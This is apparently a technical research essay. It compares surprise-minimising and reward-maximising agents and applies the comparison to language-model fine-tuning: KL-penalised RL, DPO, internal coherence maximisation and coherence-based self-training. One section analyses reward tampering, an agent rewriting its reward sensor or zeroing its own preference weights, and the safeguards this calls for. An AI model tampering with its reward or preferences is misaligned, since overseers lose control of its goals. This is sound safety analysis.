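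| $d$ ($y$ for certain) | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0 |
| $c$ ($z$ for certain) | 0 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 |

When $C$ is fixed, the scores rank the actions by expected reward. When $v = 0.5$, the agent prefers $c$ to $b$, so it would rather have $z$ for certain than a gamble between two much better outcomes. It also ranks $b$ below both $a$ and $d$, which no assignment of rewards to outcomes can produce, because the expected reward of $b$ is the average of the expected rewards of $a$ and $d$. At any finite $v$, the score of $b$ is worse than the average of the scores of $a$ and $d$, because no single $C'$ is best for both $x$ and $y$. The equivalence with expected reward is therefore exact only when the preference is fixed.

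An agent with complete freedom, at $v = 0$, comes to prefer whatever its action brings about. Its remaining score is the entropy of the outcome, so it cares only about predictability and is indifferent between $x$ and $z$. If it minimises divergence instead, every action scores zero, including the gamble. The same happens with Richardson's encoding if the agent may set every cost to zero. Such an agent might do anything, and even the smallest penalty for leaving a bad situation would make it stay.

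The result also depends on whether the agent acts or revises its preference first, so two agents that start with the same preferences can end up with different ones. Suppose the agent is getting $z$ and resolves its conflict one step at a time. If it acts first, it moves to $x$ and then revises its preference to favour $x$. If it revises its preference first, and shifts it more than about 22% of the way from $C$ to certainty of $z$, then $z$ becomes its preferred outcome and it stays where it is.

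An agent can avoid this by using its present preferences to judge any proposed revision to them. Under the original $C$, $z$ is more surprising than $x$, so the agent rejects any revision that would lead it to choose $z$ in future. It could change the stored copy of $C$, but it keeps its preference because the score it minimises always uses the original.

Samiei and colleagues suggest that systems which resolve conflicts among explicit, adjustable beliefs may be safer than ones that rigidly pursue a fixed goal. An agent that could give up its goal would have less reason to resist people who obstructed it, but it might stop doing what it was built for. Their experiments don't include an agent with preferences. Whether such a system is safer depends on which beliefs it may adjust and whom those adjustments favour.

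### Altering a reward signal

A defender of the equivalence can reply that reward maximisers have this problem too. Suppose a machine receives its reward as a number from a sensor whose output it can rewrite. If it maximises the number it receives, it sets the output to the highest value whatever happens outside, so $x$ and $z$ become equally good. If it instead applies its present reward function to the outcomes it predicts, it has no reason to tamper with the sensor, because a false reading doesn't bring about $x$. In both frameworks, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it judges a change by the old standard or the new one.

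The parallel is close for Richardson's encoding, where setting every cost to zero is like setting every reward to its maximum. It fails for preference distributions, because the exponential translation needs the same rewards for every action, so that $\log Z$ cancels.

Suppose the agent can set the reward for each outcome anywhere from 0 to 10, again with $\beta = 1$. A reward maximiser can set all three to 10 and collect 10 every time. The corresponding preference distribution is uniform, so every outcome has a surprise of 1.10. An agent that minimises surprise and is getting $z$ does better to set the reward for $z$ to 10 and the other two to 0, which lowers its surprise to about 0.0001. Lowering the rewards of outcomes it isn't getting reduces its surprise, but would gain a reward maximiser nothing. So two objectives that rank all lotteries the same way when the rewards are fixed can favour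 different changes to the rewards.

The two frameworks also require different safeguards. In the standard theory, the reward function is part of the problem, not something the agent chooses. The agent can tamper with the reward signal only if one of its actions can affect it, and a designer can try to prevent that. When an agent minimises inconsistency, revising a preference is the same kind of step as learning from data and lowers the same score. The designer has to explicitly forbid changes to the preference while still letting the agent revise its beliefs. The designer must also prevent the agent from setting the preference's weight to zero, which would remove its conflicts as effectively as deleting it.

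## Reward and coherence in training language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain it to predict a large body of text, which minimises surprise, and then often fine-tune it to maximise a reward. Because both objectives train the same model, it is a practical test of the equivalence.

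### Reward with a penalty for change

Let $\pi_0(o)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $o$ to some prompt. The reward $r(o)$ may come from a second model fitted to people's judgements, or from a program that checks the answer. To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, developers subtract a penalty and maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

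The penalty weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in earlier formulas, although papers in this field usually call it $\beta$. This is Ortega and Braun's objective with the original model as the default, so the solution is

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\, e^{r(o)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Suppose the original model gives answers $x$, $y$ and $z$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 as before. At $\lambda = 1$, the solution gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.43 and 0.39. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it gives them 0.71, 0.29 and 0.0002.

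As in Ortega and Braun's case, maximising this objective is the same as minimising the divergence from the solution, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) applies to fine-tuning. So $\pi^*$ acts as a preference distribution. The match is with divergence, not expected surprise, because the penalty contains an entropy term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts, which turns the objective into

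$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[r + \lambda \log \pi_0\bigr] + \lambda H(\pi).$$

Surprise under the original model thus acts as a penalty in the same units as reward. $\pi^*$ depends only on the product of each answer's original probability and the exponential of its reward divided by $\lambda$, much as only the product of prior and loss matters in Wald's theory. Doubling an answer's original probability and lowering its reward by $\lambda \log 2$ therefore leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

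*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the optimality variable from control as inference is the evidence, and fine-tuning approximates the posterior, $\pi^*$.

With that variable, an agent could infer good luck along with good actions. This flaw doesn't matter when a model writes a single answer, because the only randomness is in its choice of words, but it can return when an agent uses tools or deals with other people. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole trajectories, but the proof assumes that the agent can produce any distribution over them. If a trajectory includes chance events outside the agent's control, matching $\pi^*$ may require changing the odds of those events.

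*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an early analysis of risks from text predictors, applied the Bayesian reading to fine-tuning. On this reading, a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update, and a weak one to treating the evidence as nearly certain. But the paper also reported that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training early.

### Reading a reward off a model

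*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(o) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(o)}{\pi_0(o)} + \lambda \log Z.$$

The method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $o_1$ to $o_2$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(r(o_1) - r(o_2))})$. Two answers to the same prompt have the same $\lambda \log Z$, so it cancels, as $\log Z$ did in the exponential translation, and the predicted preference depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to the answers. Developers can therefore adjust $\pi$ directly to make people's recorded choices as unsurprising as possible, without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

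Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 to two answers, and the fine-tuned model assigns 0.2 to each. At $\lambda = 1$, the implied reward of the first answer exceeds that of the second by $\log 2 - \log(2/3) = \log 3$, so the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 75% of the time.

Any language model that gives positive probability to the same answers as the original model has an implied reward of the kind described in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", just as any behaviour maximises some reward. The subtitle's claim becomes testable when the implied reward is used to predict human comparisons, because those predictions may be wrong.

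### How the formula has fared

The mathematics remains sound. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still derives the method this way, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) rederives $\pi^*$. Recent criticism concerns the properties of $\pi^*$ and whether training reaches it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few answers, because $\pi^*$ gives positive probability to everything the original model could produce. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows how weak this guarantee is. If the best strategy for a problem has an original probability of 0.1 and a reward at least 1 higher than any other, then at $\lambda = 0.1$, $\pi^*$ uses it at least 99.96% of the time. The other strategies still have positive probability, but a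 user would hardly ever see them.

*SAGE* (2026) considers tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For these tasks, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If one correct line of reasoning starts out a thousand times rarer than another correct one, it stays a thousand times rarer, so the model explores little beyond the reasoning that was already likely.

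Training can also lose good answers that $\pi^*$ would keep. Suppose the original model splits its answers evenly between two correct methods. If training drops one, the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$ is only $\log 2$, a penalty of 0.07 at $\lambda = 0.1$. The reverse divergence, of $\pi_0$ from $\pi$, is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during training and attributes falling performance to the loss of answers in this way.

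*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and argues that the penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the running example, it would produce $x$ and $y$ in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The modified reward depends on the agent's own distribution, as do the rewards that make a divergence minimiser look like a reward maximiser.

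### Labels that predict one another

All these methods need a reward or human comparisons, and people can't reliably judge some of the tasks that developers care about. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have a pretrained model label its own training examples. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set of labels $D$ the score

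$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. $I(D)$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

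1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks an example, favouring those with logical links to examples it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keeps the best.
4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it accepts with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

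Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
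| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |

On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues doubted their results at first because they seemed too good, so one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also tested randomly corrupted labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's, which worked much worse. The model therefore benefited from the pattern of ICM's labels as well as their accuracy.

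They then trained a reward model on 5,000 ICM-labelled comparisons and used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code, but the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models. On a benchmark for reward models, the ICM version did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels but better than one trained on 512.

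ICM also has a version of the dark room problem, because labels are easy to predict from one another when they are all the same. Without the check for contradictions, the search almost always gave every example the same label on the helpfulness task. It rarely did so on the truthfulness task, although the rule that two different answers can't both be true would allow a search to mark everything false.

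Logical consistency doesn't determine which way round the search should assign the labels either. Suppose it must judge whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether lying is more harmless than honesty. It can consistently label either claim true and the other false. The pretrained model determines which labelling the search prefers, because it has learned from its training text how people use the word "harmless". SMiRL doesn't start with such knowledge, so swapping $x$ and $z$ throughout its history made no difference to its total reward.

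This dependence on the pretrained model limits ICM. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a similar problem in less artificial tasks. They tested several methods that use no labels for the task, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. Almost every method, when used to judge whether political statements were accurate, produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than they matched the facts. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The methods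 also assigned about as much confidence to their labels for contested political claims as to those for arithmetic.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some reinforcement learning methods use a model's own confidence as the reward. The reward may be the average log-probability of the words in an answer, or 1 if the answer agrees with the majority of the model's answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that all such methods sharpen the distribution the model started with.

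The penalised solution shows why. If the reward is $\log \pi_0(o)$, then

$$\pi^*(o) \propto \pi_0(o)\, e^{\log \pi_0(o)/\lambda} = \pi_0(o)^{1 + 1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. One round of training at $\lambda = 1$ raises the probability of the first answer to 0.69. If each round starts from the last round's model, that probability rises to 0.84 after two rounds and 0.96 after three, whether or not the answer is correct.

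In He and colleagues' experiments, performance consistently rose and then fell, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse. Early results also suggested that a model can keep improving if its reward comes from checking answers, which is often easier than producing them.

### The most probable set of answers

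Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why training without labels works at all. They consider a policy $\pi$ that fixes one answer $a_n$ to each question $s_n$ in a list. Its coherence is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid s_n, \text{earlier questions and answers}).$$

In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never use it. They choose mustard or another sauce for burgers, and ketchup or another sauce for fries, and each of the four combinations accounts for 17.5% of all people. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%) and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries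 by the same margin.

Reversing the sign gives the surprise of the whole set of answers in bits, which is also the set's ideal code length. The most coherent policy is therefore the one whose answers have the shortest description. This assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is true of a Bayesian model but only approximately true of a language model that reads earlier answers in its prompt.

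ICM's score conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones, so a set of answers can score well even if the set as a whole is unlikely. Suppose 1% of people put jam on both foods and nobody puts it on only one. Either jam answer makes the other certain, so the pair gets a perfect score of 0 for mutual prediction, the same as mayonnaise, but its coherence is only −6.64. A single label repeated everywhere can do well on both scores, because after the first few repetitions a language model gives the rest a high probability.

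Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to find coherent policies. The algorithm repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Before each draw, it raises the probabilities of the possible answers to the power $\beta$ and rescales them. In the long run, it visits each policy with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(\pi)}$. In the sauce example, mayonnaise on both comes up 30% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 79% at $\beta = 5$.

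The proof requires that the sampler can get from any policy to any other by changing one answer at a time. In the sauce example, where nobody mixes mayonnaise with another sauce, this is possible only if such mixtures have at least a small probability. Even then, the sampler may take a very long time to switch from mayonnaise to another sauce.

Qiu and colleagues also say that a debate between two copies of a model is an exact case of Gibbs sampling. This is true if the debaters take turns, but in their pseudocode both reply simultaneously, each to the other's previous argument, so the two current arguments belong to separate chains of replies. For example, suppose one debater chooses a burger sauce and the other a fries sauce at $\beta = 1$. Even if the model has only a small chance of mixing sauces, they would end up with mayonnaise on only one food about 42% of the time.

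### What the accuracy bound requires

Qiu and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen labelled questions and its accuracy on the whole list. With probability $1 - \delta$, for every policy at once, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 labelled questions and $\delta = 0.05$, a policy with a 100-bit description has a gap of at most 32 percentage points. For a policy with a 1,000-bit description, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that correct labels exist to measure accuracy against, and coherence alone doesn't guarantee accuracy.

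In another theorem, the lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model supplying the probabilities, the prior, is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation to that distribution. The result requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the policy's description length, so for a 100-bit policy it concerns failures far rarer than one in $2^{100}$. (The printed bound has the wrong sign on an entropy term, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior.) Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than others in typical cases, and they haven't compared theirs with other forms of regularisation. Their argument that one can drop the labels and optimise coherence alone is a conjecture.

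### The experiments

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran their sampler on 100 school maths problems with a small Llama model. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds in the best setting. On problems not used in the sampling, accuracy rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark under different test conditions, so the sampler may mainly have recovered ability the model already had.

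To prevent collapse, Qiu and colleagues had the sampler draw half of its answers using only the initial context. They compare this to the penalty for moving away from the original model. They needed a constraint on the model even without an outside reward.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one by one. The honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions helped to predict one another. That measure is coherence minus the sum of the separate log-probabilities. The honest solutions' lower log-probabilities therefore raised their score, so the result doesn't show that they had higher coherence.

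A third experiment shows that coherence can favour a uniform style instead of accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds of sampling. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked and say that two others gave less consistent results.

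### Coherence as a reward

If a pretrained model supplies a fixed probability $P(\pi)$ for every policy, coherence is simply

$$R(\pi) = \log_2 P(\pi).$$

This is a log-prior over whole policies, and maximising it is ordinary reward maximisation. By the exponential translation, maximising it also minimises surprise with $P$ as the preference distribution, so the formal equivalence covers these methods too.

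The reward is for the whole set of answers and isn't a sum of separate rewards for each one. If it were, mayonnaise on both foods and mustard with ketchup would have the same total reward as the two mixed pairs, mayonnaise with ketchup and mustard with mayonnaise. The totals differ because the mixed pairs have probability zero, which makes their coherence minus infinity. Abel and colleagues used the same argument for Alice's task. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't represent this objective, but one that scores all the answers together can.

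The target also comes from a different source. In penalised fine-tuning, people's judgements or a checking program supply $r$, while the original model supplies $\log \pi_0$. If $r$ is zero, the best model is the original one. Without outside reward, a method can change the model only by giving more weight to outputs that are already probable, as raising $\beta$ above 1 does. This can correct a mistake that conflicts with the model's other answers, but it can't introduce a goal that the prior lacks. A reward of 1 for choosing the poem about the sun would specify the task that ICM couldn't find.

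Qiu and colleagues reply to a similar worry, that the method may settle on coherent but false answers. They say the pretrained model's knowledge rules out most such answers, but concede that the method can fail if the truth isn't more coherent than a typical set of answers. They also suggest pursuing other aims by using a different prior, such as a model trained to behave safely. That would work only if someone had already trained that model towards the aim, perhaps with rewards.

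### From answers to actions

The models in these experiments label examples or answer questions that someone else has chosen, and their answers don't change which questions come next. A model controls its own words, so the distribution it chooses is also the distribution of outcomes it gets. An agent in the world lacks this control, because its outcomes also depend on chance and on states it can't see.

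An agent that could choose its own questions might raise its coherence by sticking to easy ones, which is the dark room problem again. Ten questions with obvious answers have a coherence near 0, while ten independent questions, each with two equally likely answers, have a coherence of −10. The problem doesn't show up when the list of questions is fixed.

The experiments also do not show what an agent would do if it could alter the model that defines coherence. Qiu and colleagues' main theory keeps that model fixed, and the fine-tuning version of their algorithm starts each round from the original model. They warn that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to collapse. In ICM's assistant experiment, coherence only determined the labels used to train the reward model. The assistant then maximised the reward model's scores like any other reward.
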